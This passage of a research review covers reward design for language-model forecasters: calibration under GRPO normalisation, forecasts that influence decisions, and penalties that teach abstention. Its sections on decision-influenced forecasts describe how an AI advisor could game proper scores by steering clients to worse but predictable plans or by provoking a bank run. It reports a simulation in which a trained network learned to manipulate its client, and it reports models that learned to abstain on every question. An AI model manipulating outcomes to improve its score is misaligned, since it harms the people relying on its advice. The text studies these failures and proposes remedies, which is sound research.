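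The first test used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own hidden probability. With the division, a very simple model learned to give 99% for every category above 50% and 1% for every category below it. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. It was right about 75% of the time either way, and the gap between 99% confidence and 75% accuracy accounts for almost all of the larger error.

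In the second test, Qwen3-4B, a small language model, predicted whether reducing the activity of a gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene expression in cells. Calibration error was 0.292 with division by the standard deviation and 0.036 without it. Accuracy was almost the same, at 67% and 68%, so a developer who checked only whether the forecasts fell on the right side of 50% would have missed the miscalibration. Two other common training methods that don't divide by the standard deviation also gave well-calibrated forecasts.

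The same thing happened with real-world events. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model with the Brier reward on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. With the division, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without it, the share was 7.9%. In one answer, the overconfident model hedged in words, writing that the probability was 1 "unless I'm missing something", but the forecasting reward scored only the number.

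Removing the division sometimes made the model switch languages or write gibberish. Penalties for such output and training on 100,000 more questions reduced this problem, after which 13.1% of forecasts were in the extreme bands.

### How far the comparison generalizes

The five-score comparison covers one model, one set of news questions and, for three of the scores, a single training run. Turtel and colleagues used the same settings for every reward. This keeps the comparison controlled but may favour some scores, because a learning rate that suits the Brier reward may not suit the much larger log penalties. Three of the five authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, which sells forecasting tools and whose software produced the questions. They have an interest in showing that this kind of training works, but less obviously in whether log or Brier does better.

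No one appears to have repeated the comparison with another model. In the nearest later work, Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, another open-weight model, under both rewards, with and without the division. Their Brier score adds the squared errors over every possible outcome, so it runs from 0 to 2.

| Reward | Division by standard deviation? | Brier score | Log loss | Unusable forecasts (of 3,188) |
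|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | No | 0.673 | 1.515 | 3 |
| Log | No | 0.687 | 1.542 | 13 |
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | 2.005 | 121 |
| Log | Yes | 0.779 | 2.127 | 10 |

Without the division, the Brier-trained model in Ye and colleagues' study did slightly better on both measures, whereas the log-trained models did in Turtel and colleagues' three-seed test. Ye and colleagues weren't trying to compare the two rewards, and part of the gap comes from the log-trained model's ten extra unusable forecasts, which received the worst possible score. Their log reward also had the one-sided floor that makes it improper. The two studies give little reason to expect either reward to produce more accurate forecasts in general.

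Under the log reward, the division worsened the Brier score by 0.092, more than six times the gap between the log and Brier rewards without the division. It caused no statistically significant change in how often the model's top choice was correct. It mainly hurt calibration by making the forecasts too extreme, as Bereket and Leskovec's analysis predicts.

The forecasting company Mantic found training more stable with the Brier reward than with the log reward, and suggests that this is because the Brier score is bounded. Mantic trained GPT-OSS-120B, the same model as in the five-score comparison, on about 10,000 questions, and describes the work in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines. Training with the Brier reward raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8 on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Turtel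 and colleagues trained the same model with a clipped log reward and did not report instability, so limiting the penalty may be enough to keep training stable.

### Other forecasters trained on outcomes

Several other projects show that rewarding models by scoring their probabilities against outcomes can improve calibration, but they can't show which score is better because their models, questions and sources of evidence all differ. In their survey of the field, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) decline to rank systems across papers, partly because an audit of 12 benchmark papers found that many left out important details of their set-ups.

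In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) had the clearest success with the log reward. They trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions generated from news articles, without dividing by the standard deviation, and tested it on 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus. Calibration error fell from 0.218 to 0.104, and the Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179. The untrained model was barely better than always saying 50%, which would score 0.25, and taking the median of seven of its forecasts improved the score only to 0.239. A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211 without this training.

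In most of these projects, the model made its forecasts from evidence that someone else had collected. *FutureWorld* (2026) points out that training can't improve how a model searches for information in this setup. Ye and colleagues' system, AlphaBet, learned both to search for news articles and to forecast from them. Training with the Brier reward on 1,028 events lowered its score from 0.731 to 0.626 on their main test, again on the scale from 0 to 2.

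Ye and colleagues then separated the two skills by giving the trained and untrained models the same articles. The trained model scored about 0.06 better. Replacing the untrained model's articles with the trained model's improved scores by only 0.011 to 0.016, whichever model read them. Most of the measured gain therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities, the skill the score rewards most directly.

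Training on outcomes can also produce a hedge that carries no information. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, trained small models on resolved questions and gave them access to old versions of Wikipedia articles. The models repeatedly settled on 50% for every question. Levy argues that single outcomes were too noisy a signal at that scale, since a 17% forecast that a die will land on six is correct but looks bad whenever a six comes up.

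To test this, Levy took maths problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a probability. A small model got about 75% of the answers right when the reward compared its answer with the true number. When the reward instead used a random yes or no drawn with that probability, the model averaged about 65%, no better than when it was rewarded only for using the right format. These runs used 512 examples, while the more successful projects used thousands of questions. They also used the version of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation, and in a note added in October 2026 Levy says this weakens the thesis's results on outcome-based training.

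Levy had more success using Polymarket prices as the target instead of outcomes. Given the same short news summaries, a model with 1.5 billion parameters ended up closer to the market's probabilities than the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Using a price also avoids the distortion described above, because the target is the same every time the model answers the question, and dividing the rewards doesn't change which forecast scores best. But the reward then measures agreement with the market, so the model has an incentive to copy traders even where they are too cautious or too confident.

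## What happens when the forecast influences the decision?

Proper scores make honesty optimal on the assumption that a forecast does not affect the outcome. Advice usually affects the outcome because clients use it to decide what to do. An advisor can then improve its accuracy score by steering the client towards whichever option is easiest to predict, even if that option is worse.

### The two-plan example

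Suppose a firm must choose between two plans for finishing a project. The advisor believes plan A has a 60% chance of meeting the deadline and plan B has a 10% chance. It gives a forecast for each, and the firm adopts the plan with the higher forecast. The firm then scores only that plan's forecast, since nobody learns how the other plan would have turned out.

| Forecasts given | Plan adopted | Real chance of success | Expected Brier loss | Expected log loss |
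|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 60%, B 10% (honest) | A | 60% | 0.24 | 0.673 |
| A 5%, B 10% | B | 10% | 0.09 | 0.325 |
| A 60%, B 61% | B | 10% | 0.35 | 0.897 |

By claiming that plan A has only a 5% chance, the advisor cuts its expected Brier loss from 0.24 to 0.09 and its log loss by about half. Exaggerating plan B's chance wouldn't help, because the firm would then test the inflated forecast. The lie about plan A is never exposed, because the firm rejects that plan and never sees its outcome. Over many such projects, the advisor's scored forecasts would be perfectly calibrated and would look more decisive than honest ones.

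Under both scores, an honest advisor's expected loss is highest when a plan has a 50% chance of success and lowest when the chance is 0% or 100%. The advisor can therefore improve its expected score by steering the firm to a worse plan whenever that plan's chance of success is further from 50% than the better plan's. If the chances were 90% and 40%, honest advice would also get the best expected score. If every plan had less than a 50% chance, the advisor would get its best expected score by steering the firm to the worst one.

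Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that changing the score cannot solve this problem in general. As *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) restates the result, no symmetric score can guarantee that a client gets the best plan when the client has a single advisor and always adopts the plan that looks best. A symmetric score is one that doesn't depend on which outcomes the client wants. Each remedy gives up one of these conditions.

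### Choosing at random

Decision markets, which Robin Hanson proposed in 1999, use a separate prediction market for each option. Traders take turns revising a public forecast and earn whatever their revision adds to its score. The client adopts the option with the best final forecast and cancels the other markets.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how a trader can exploit this. A company is choosing between solar and wind energy, and the markets put the chance of a profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If the trader only corrects the solar forecast, the company chooses wind and cancels the solar market, so the trader earns nothing for the correction. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which the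 trader considers the worse option, and the trader expects to earn 2/9 of a point.

Their remedy is for the client to choose at random, giving every option some chance, and to divide each score by the probability of choosing that option. Suppose the firm adopts the plan with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other plan 5% of the time. An honest advisor's expected Brier loss is then

0.95 × (0.24/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.09/0.05) = 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33.

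The probabilities cancel, so the advisor faces the full loss on both forecasts whichever plan the firm favours. Claiming 5% for plan A now raises the expected loss to 0.63.

Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market needs this randomness to make honesty strictly optimal, because traders have no reason to be accurate about an option the client will never try. With a single advisor, the client must randomise after almost every possible set of forecasts. The proof assumes that advisors care only about their average score and don't mind which option the client takes.

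The drawback is that the firm sometimes adopts a plan it knows to be worse. In the example, its overall chance of success falls from 60% to 57.5%. Choosing plan B less often makes this drop smaller but the scores more volatile. If the firm adopts plan B and it succeeds, an honest advisor's loss is 0.81/0.05 = 16.2. If the firm chose plan B only once in a thousand times, that loss would be 810. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that small probabilities also expose the client to large worst-case losses. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to occasionally taking a terrible option, and that training a model this way requires more data as the probabilities shrink.

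### Giving the advisor a stake in success

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a client who always follows the recommendation. The simplest solution is to give the advisor a fixed share of the project. If success is worth $100,000, a 1% share is worth $600 on average under plan A and $100 under plan B. This gives the advisor a reason to recommend plan A, but no reason to report its chance of success accurately. To get an accurate number as well, the client can sell shares at rising prices. The advisor will keep buying until the next share costs more than the advisor expects it to pay, so the number of shares it buys shows how likely it thinks success is.

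For a plan that either succeeds or fails, one version of this scheme amounts to the Brier score plus a bonus of 1 point for success. If the plan's chance of success is *q*, an honest advisor expects *q* − *q*(1 − *q*) = *q*². That is 0.36 for plan A and 0.01 for plan B, so the advisor prefers the same plan as the firm. Misreporting the adopted plan's chance of success still lowers the expected score by the square of the error. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) similarly shows that adding a suitably scaled proper score can make a reward based on the client's benefit strictly proper.

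A bonus of only 0.2 points for success is too small, because the advisor would expect −0.12 from plan A and −0.07 from plan B, and would still prefer plan B. For the scheme to work with any pair of plans, an honest advisor's expected reward must rise with the chance of success. Under the Brier score, the smallest bonus that guarantees this is 1 point. No fixed bonus guarantees it under log loss. With a 1-point bonus, for example, the advisor would prefer a plan that is certain to fail, which has an expected reward of zero, to plan A, which has an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073.

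Oesterheld and Conitzer also prove that this approach limits what the client can learn. The reward can give the advisor a strict incentive to report the expected value of the recommended plan honestly, but not other details, such as the chance of a particular disaster. Rewarding accurate predictions of those details would encourage the advisor to recommend plans that make them easy to predict. Advisors also can't be allowed to profit when the project fails, so they can't bet against it, and an advisor with no new information still receives a reward.

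The client must also be able to put a value on every outcome, which Hudson considers difficult in general. A stake in the client's satisfaction may give the advisor a reason to change what the client wants or reports. The advisor may also already prefer one decision for its own reasons. For that case, *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes scores that compensate experts for decisions they like less.

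### Scoring advisors against each other

Hudson's solution needs at least two advisors. Each one's reward is its accuracy score minus the average score of the others. If two advisors are both honest, each gets zero whether the firm adopts plan A or plan B, so neither gains by steering the firm to the more predictable plan.

Suppose one advisor falsely claims that plan A has a 5% chance while the other honestly says 60%. Under one of Hudson's decision rules, the firm uses the most favourable forecast for each plan, so it still adopts plan A. The dishonest advisor expects to score 0.30 less than the honest one. If both claim 5%, the firm adopts plan B and both get zero, but either could gain 0.30 by telling the truth. Each advisor therefore does better by being honest, whether or not the other is.

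Hudson proves that among symmetric scores, only this kind of zero-sum competition can overcome the earlier impossibility result. The proofs assume that every advisor knows the true probabilities. Real advisors have different information and make different mistakes, and Hudson leaves a theory of that case to future work. The basic scheme also gives advisors only a weak incentive to be honest about plans that the client rejects.

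### Forecasts that change the event

A forecast can also change the event. Suppose the supplier from the earlier example sees the advisor's forecasts and gives priority to customers who expect their parts on time. If the advisor says 80%, the chance of on-time delivery is 80%. Each percentage point added to or subtracted from the forecast moves that chance by 0.2 points in the same direction. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a forecast like 80% a fixed point, because it is accurate even after it has influenced the event. They use fixed points as their standard of honesty.

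The honest forecast of 80% has an expected Brier loss of 0.16. If the advisor says 90%, the chance of on-time delivery rises to 82%, and the expected loss is 0.82 × 0.01 + 0.18 × 0.81 = 0.154. The forecast is now wrong by 8 percentage points, which adds 0.0064 to the loss, but the delivery is more predictable, which reduces the loss by 0.0124. In this example, reporting 90% gives the lowest possible expected loss.

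The best report's error, meaning its distance from the event's true chance, depends on the forecast's influence, which is how much that chance changes for each point of change in the forecast. Under the Brier score, unless the best report is 0 or 1, its error equals the influence multiplied by the report's distance from 50%. Here that is 0.2 × 40 = 8 points. Oesterheld and colleagues prove an upper limit on this error, which for yes-or-no events equals half the maximum influence. With an influence of 0.2, the best report is never wrong by more than 10 points.

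The paper also proves that no strictly proper score avoids the problem completely. For any such score, some situations have exactly one fixed point, yet a different report scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts influence events, this almost always happens.

For yes-or-no events, a specially designed score can make the error as small as the client likes, but it must penalise the same misreport far more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. A model trained on such a score might forecast poorly where the penalties are small. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small. All these results assume that the advisor knows how its forecast will affect the event and picks the report with the best expected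 score.

Some situations have several fixed points. In an example from the same paper, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers withdraw their money if the forecast alarms them. After a forecast of *p*, the chance of a run is

*p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all prove accurate. Their expected Brier losses are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so among these honest forecasts, the AI scores equally well with a calm bank or a panic, and worse with the forecast in between. If the AI can report any number, it minimises its expected loss by forecasting 100%, which raises the probability of a run to 94.6% and gives a loss of 0.054. The best forecast at the low end, about 3%, has a loss of 0.078. Under log loss, the best forecast is about 97%, which also makes a panic likely.

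A calibration check may not reveal that a forecaster has harmfully influenced events. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that forecasts can shape outcomes and match the outcomes' probabilities exactly, yet explain none of the variation between cases. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to a model of yes-or-no forecasting and constructs a simple class of scores that removes the incentive to manipulate events.

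Another approach is to ask the advisor what would happen under each possible decision. Boeken and colleagues describe officials who order social distancing only if an advisor puts the chance of a wave of Covid-19 cases above 50%. In their simplified example, distancing always prevents the wave and inaction always allows it, so any single forecast is wrong. The advisor can instead say that there will be many cases without distancing and few with it, which is correct whatever the officials do. But if the officials use these forecasts to choose a policy, the advisor can gain by misdescribing the policy they reject, as in the two-plan example. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scores generally fail to prevent this.

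### Have trained models learned to do this?

There appears to be no direct evidence yet that a language model has learned to steer people towards predictable outcomes because its training rewarded accuracy. The outcomes scored in the forecasting experiments described earlier could not have taught a model to do this. Turtel and colleagues, for example, used events that had already happened, so no forecast could affect them.

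Training can remain safe even when forecasts influence events, if each update treats the observed outcomes as fixed. Suppose the delivery advisor starts with a forecast of 50%, which leads to a 74% chance of on-time delivery. Retraining on those outcomes moves the forecast to 74%, which raises the chance to 78.8%, and further rounds bring the forecast to the honest 80%. In the bank example, the same process settles at 10% if it starts below 60% and at 90% if it starts above. The starting point could therefore still lead to a panic, but the training gives the advisor no incentive to cause one.

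Reinforcement learning on live advice would be riskier. If developers score a forecast after the client has acted on it, training will tend to reinforce replies that steered the client to a predictable option, even without deliberate manipulation. Hudson describes other ways a model could come to steer clients, including searching for the forecast with the best expected score and competition that favours models with the best records. A model trained only on past events might also generalise badly once its forecasts influence decisions.

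The closest experiment is a small simulation by Hudson. A neural network forecast eight possible outcomes for each of eight actions, and a simulated client usually chose actions that looked good. The network was trained on log loss, with updates that accounted for how its forecasts changed the client's choice. It became increasingly accurate about the actions the client chose, while its accuracy across all actions rose and then fell sharply. The client's benefit stopped improving at about the time these two measures diverged. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy and the client's benefit both kept rising. Zero-sum scoring also reduced manipulation in networks that had already learned to manipulate.

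This result shows that accuracy training can produce manipulation when the training updates account for the forecast's influence on the client. Hudson deliberately built that influence into the updates, so the result doesn't show how often manipulation would arise in ordinary training.

A language model's wording may also sway whoever judges the result, a risk that numerical forecasts mostly avoid. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, considers a language model that reads several proposals, chooses one, decides whether it worked and assigns the payments, so a persuasive proposal could influence its own grade. Della Penna proves that if payments range from 0 to 1 and a report can shift the probabilities of different verdicts by up to 5 percentage points, the advantage of honesty can shrink by as much as 0.10. By comparison, an advisor whose estimate is 70% gains only 0.04 under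 the Brier score by reporting 70% instead of 50%. Larger payments can outweigh an advisor's interest in the decision, but they don't help when the advisor can sway the judge, because the gain from doing so grows with the payments. The paper proposes ways to measure this influence in working systems but reports no measurements.

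## Do rewards for saying "I don't know" produce honest abstention?

Developers can encourage a model to say "I don't know" by deducting points for wrong answers or by awarding points for abstaining. Either way, the model scores best by answering only when its confidence exceeds a threshold that the developers choose. Trained models follow this rule only roughly. Moderate penalties have led small models to abstain mostly on questions they find hard, but harsher penalties have led some of them to abstain on everything.

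### The answer threshold

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *k* points. If the model's best answer has probability *p* of being right, giving it earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average. That is more than zero when

*p* > *k*/(1 + *k*).

The right-hand side is the answer threshold. When *k* is 0 the threshold is 0, so under the right-or-wrong reward, any chance of being correct makes guessing better than abstaining. The rule is called Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it.

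If abstaining also earns a bonus *b*, answering pays when *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) > *b*, so the threshold becomes

(*b* + *k*)/(1 + *k*).

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a bonus of 0.5 for abstaining with no penalty for wrong answers makes answering worthwhile only above 50% confidence. A penalty of 1 with no bonus gives the same threshold. With a bonus of 1 or more, answering never has a higher expected score than abstaining.

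In the supplier example, the advisor believes there is a 70% chance that the parts will arrive on time. With a penalty of 1, "yes" scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, compared with 0 for abstaining, so the advisor should answer. With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75% and "yes" scores 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 on average, so it should abstain. Answering and abstaining score the same at a penalty of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. On any yes-or-no question, one answer has at least a 50% chance of being right, so abstaining scores higher only if the penalty is above 1.

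### What an abstention hides

When the advisor honestly abstains, the firm learns only that the advisor's confidence is below the threshold. If the penalty is 3 and the firm asks for the exact delivery date, the advisor says "I don't know" whether its best guess has a 5% or a 65% chance of being right.

The firm in the earlier example should buy backup when the probability that the parts will be on time is below 60%. If it asks only whether they will be on time, "I don't know" could mean any probability from 25% to 75%. The firm should buy backup at 30% but not at 70%, so it can't decide from that answer alone.

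With a penalty of 1.5, the threshold would be 60%, and this firm's advisor would say "yes" exactly when backup isn't worth buying. But the second firm's backup is cheaper, so its cutoff is 80% and it would need an advisor trained with a penalty of 4.

### Averaging over every threshold

An advisor that states its confidence can serve both firms, and developers can turn the abstention game into a reward for doing so. Suppose the model gives an answer with stated confidence *c*. For each threshold *t* between 0 and 1, developers count the answer if *c* is above *t* and treat it as an abstention otherwise. Wrong answers that count incur a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*), which produces threshold *t*. Developers then average the scores over all thresholds, weighting each by 2(1 − *t*) so that low thresholds count more.

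1. A correct answer earns 1 point at every threshold below *c*. The weighted total is 2*c* − *c*², which equals 1 − (1 − *c*)².
2. A wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) at every threshold below *c*. Multiplying by the weight leaves 2*t*, and the total loss is *c*².
3. Both results equal 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence.

This is the Brier score with a 1-point bonus for success, the same reward that made an advisor prefer the better of two plans. A model that believes its answer is 70% likely to be right expects a reward of 0.49 if it says so and 0.40 if it claims certainty. An honest model expects *p*², where *p* is the probability it gives its answer of being right, so it also has no reason to give a deliberately wrong answer.

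Weighting the thresholds differently gives other proper scores. If every threshold has equal weight, the model earns *c* points for any answer, plus ln(1 − *c*), which is negative, if the answer is wrong. This is MacKay's score for earthquake forecasters, with a wrong answer in place of an earthquake.

A reward with one fixed penalty is therefore a scoring rule that tests only whether the model's confidence is above a single cutoff. It gives the model no incentive to distinguish 5% confidence from 65%, or 76% from 99%.

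### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks give "I don't know" no credit. They propose stating the scoring system in each question. For example, a question could include an instruction to answer only if the model is more than 75% confident, because a mistake loses 3 points and an abstention scores 0. Some human exams already do this, including India's JEE and the AMC mathematics contests. The researchers want to change the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because these could easily outweigh new tests of hallucination.

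Stating the penalty for wrong answers also makes the comparison between models fairer. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model does best when it is high and a bold model does best when it is low. If the penalty is stated, a single model can in principle do best at every level by adjusting when it abstains.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* tests whether this would change which models developers choose. The researchers tried a simple fix for hallucination on four leading models, using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. The published scores imply the following rates when the question doesn't mention marking, though rounding in the scores means the rates may be off by a point or two.

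| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct with fix | Wrong with fix | Abstained with fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The fix cut errors by about two-thirds in three models and by a third in Claude Opus 4.5. But it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who ranks models by accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring, the fix improved every model's score at every penalty tested. With no penalty, however, the fix was different: the model chose the better of its two answers and never abstained.

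These runs date from February 2026, and all four companies have since released stronger models. Models of that generation responded to stated penalties, but not strongly enough. With a penalty of 1, telling the models about the scoring raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 their scores were negative, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, even though it had been told that 75% was the break-even point.

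### Did the models abstain needlessly?

In the same paper, a comparison of two smaller OpenAI models suggests that GPT-5-mini gave up few correct answers by abstaining. With no scoring stated, it got 16.0% of the SimpleQA questions right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the other 63.2%. The older o4-mini abstained on only 2.6%. It got more questions right (20.6%), but it got 76.8% wrong.

The researchers then told both models that only correct answers would earn credit. GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell to 1.5% and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%. It switched from abstaining to guessing on about 62% of the questions and gained 5.8 percentage points, so only about 9% of those guesses were right. Abstaining on those questions would score better under any penalty for wrong answers above about 0.1.

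Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that models responded much less to stated penalties. They gave 11 leading models questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, with penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 for wrong answers. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of their answers wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that answers everything and is right 90% of the time scores −9.1 per question, compared with 0 for abstaining.

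These results might differ because the questions differ. A model may be better at detecting that it has never seen an obscure fact than at detecting a mistake in its own reasoning. Mohamadi and colleagues also tested older models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their conclusion that instructions can't overcome training that rewarded guessing fits their own results better than the more recent ones.

### Objections to scoring abstentions

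Some researchers have argued that hallucination is inevitable, which would limit what any scoring system could achieve. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system could avoid hallucinating entirely by answering a fixed list of questions from a database and saying "I don't know" to everything else. Errors are unavoidable only for a model that has to match the statistics of its training text.

They also concede that people rarely tell an advisor how confident it should be before it answers, so a test that states a threshold is less realistic than an ordinary question. They accept that a model could learn to obey stated thresholds but keep guessing when nobody states one, and that the right penalty depends on how much harm an error would do, which differs between users. They also acknowledge that sorting replies into correct, wrong and abstained leaves no category for "probably", or for a reply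 that omits only the doubtful details.

One alternative is to require an answer to every question and grade the model's stated confidence. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, reports calibration error alongside accuracy. Kalai and colleagues object that a model could give only false answers, state 0% confidence in each, and have zero calibration error. They add that some users ignore warnings of low confidence, so withholding the answer may be safer. The first objection does not apply if the reward is correctness minus the Brier score. The same model would then earn 0, less than it could get from any answer with some chance of being right.

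### What models learned from penalties

Mohamadi and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B on puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. They repeated the training with different penalties for wrong answers, from 0 to 20. Without a penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. Penalties of 1, 2 and 5 cut errors to below 2%. The models abstained on 5–10% of the easier puzzles and 60–95% of the harder ones, so they had learned to tell the two apart.

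With a penalty of 10, the model's abstention rate on the easier puzzles rose to 97% around training step 80, then fell to 10% by step 300. The model trained with a penalty of 20 ended up abstaining on every puzzle, which scores 0. That was far from the best available behaviour, since the model trained with a penalty of 10 averaged 0.559 points per puzzle when scored with a penalty of 20.

The researchers got a smoother trade-off when they trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on competition mathematics.

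| Penalty | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.2% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

A penalty of 1 removed nearly half the errors and lowered the share of correct answers by one percentage point. A penalty of 10 lowered it by about 26 points. If the unpenalised model is a fair guide to the answers withheld under the larger penalty, about 75% of them would have been right. That is below the 91% threshold, so on average the penalty justified these abstentions, though they would frustrate a user who faced lower stakes.

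Some abstentions were partly due to chance. When a puzzle model trained with a penalty of 1 abstained, the researchers asked it the same question again. This raised its accuracy from 77.5% to 92.5%, so on another attempt it could solve many of the puzzles it had declined.

Mohamadi and colleagues also tried training one mathematics model to handle every penalty by stating a randomly chosen penalty in each question. The model became only slightly more cautious as the stated penalty rose, and it didn't match the models trained for a single penalty. They also tested a reward proposed by Damani and colleagues, which adds a Brier score on the model's stated confidence to the reward for correctness. Applying a threshold to that model's stated confidence worked as well as abstention training when errors weren't penalized, but worse when they were, especially at high penalties. In theory, the same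 honest confidence figure works for every threshold, but these figures weren't accurate enough for that, perhaps because a high threshold depends on small differences near the top of the scale.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on four-option questions from medical entrance exams. They held the penalty at 1 and varied the bonus for abstaining. A negative bonus penalizes the model for saying "I don't know".

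| Bonus | Threshold | Granite 2B: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen 4B: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0% | 61 / 39 / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7% | 60 / 33 / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78% | 56 / 27 / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100% | 48 / 10 / 41% |

At a bonus of −0.5, the threshold equals the chance of guessing one of four options correctly, so a model should never abstain, and neither model did. As the bonus rose, Qwen, the more accurate model, gradually became more cautious. Granite, which got fewer than half of the questions right before training, switched from almost never abstaining to always abstaining.

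Granite's total abstention was probably slightly too cautious even for the reward it received. With no bonus, it answered about a fifth of the questions and got 71% of those right, above the 65% threshold. If it had answered at the same rate and accuracy under the 0.3 bonus, it would have averaged 0.15 − 0.06 + 0.78 × 0.3 = 0.32 points, against 0.30 for never answering. The test had only about 100 questions, so the difference could easily be chance.

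Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, set their penalties relative to the model's accuracy. Their model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, got 70.1% of its answers right on grade-school mathematics problems before reinforcement learning. If it had to treat all problems alike, answering and abstaining would have the same expected reward at a penalty of 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. The researchers trained it for 100 steps at four penalties and tested it on 500 other problems.

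| Penalty, relative to break-even | Threshold | Abstentions after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 times | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 0.8 times | 65% | 3% |
| 1.25 times | 75% | 6% |
| 4 times | 90% | at least 99% (both runs) |

At four times the break-even penalty, the model declined even the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Its chance of success on those problems was probably above the threshold, so according to the formula it should have answered most of them. At low penalties it made the opposite mistake, answering most problems on which its earlier success rate was below the threshold.

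### Why training misses the threshold

The formula assumes that a model decides separately for each question, but training on one question also changes how the model responds to others. Suppose it has a 95% chance of being right on the easy half of its questions and 45% on the hard half, and the penalty is 9. The threshold is 90%, so it should answer the easy questions and decline the hard ones. Answering earns an average of 0.5 on an easy question and −4.5 on a hard one, so a model that answers everything averages −2. If the updates mostly shift a general tendency to answer, the losses on hard questions will teach the model to stop answering the easy ones too.

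Bottman and Oblomkov measured this kind of spillover in a logic task, where the model had to say whether a conclusion followed from given facts. Before reinforcement learning, an update on one problem moved the model's verdict on other problems by almost the same amount whether or not the conclusion followed. They didn't measure spillover for abstention, but it could explain why their mathematics model responded more to its average accuracy than to its chance of getting each problem right.

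Accuracy also changes during training. At 1.25 times the break-even penalty, answering initially lost points on average, but the model kept answering 94% of the problems. Within 40 steps, its accuracy on the training problems it answered passed 75%, the level above which answering gained points on average. Most of this improvement seems to have come from getting better at mathematics, since accuracy rose similarly at a low penalty where the model hardly ever abstained. At four times the break-even penalty, the model needed 90% accuracy for answering to gain points, but it reached only 80% in one run and 77% in the other before it stopped answering.

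Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race between learning to answer well and learning not to answer. The same process might explain why Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle model recovered from its cautious period when the penalty was 10 but not when it was 20.

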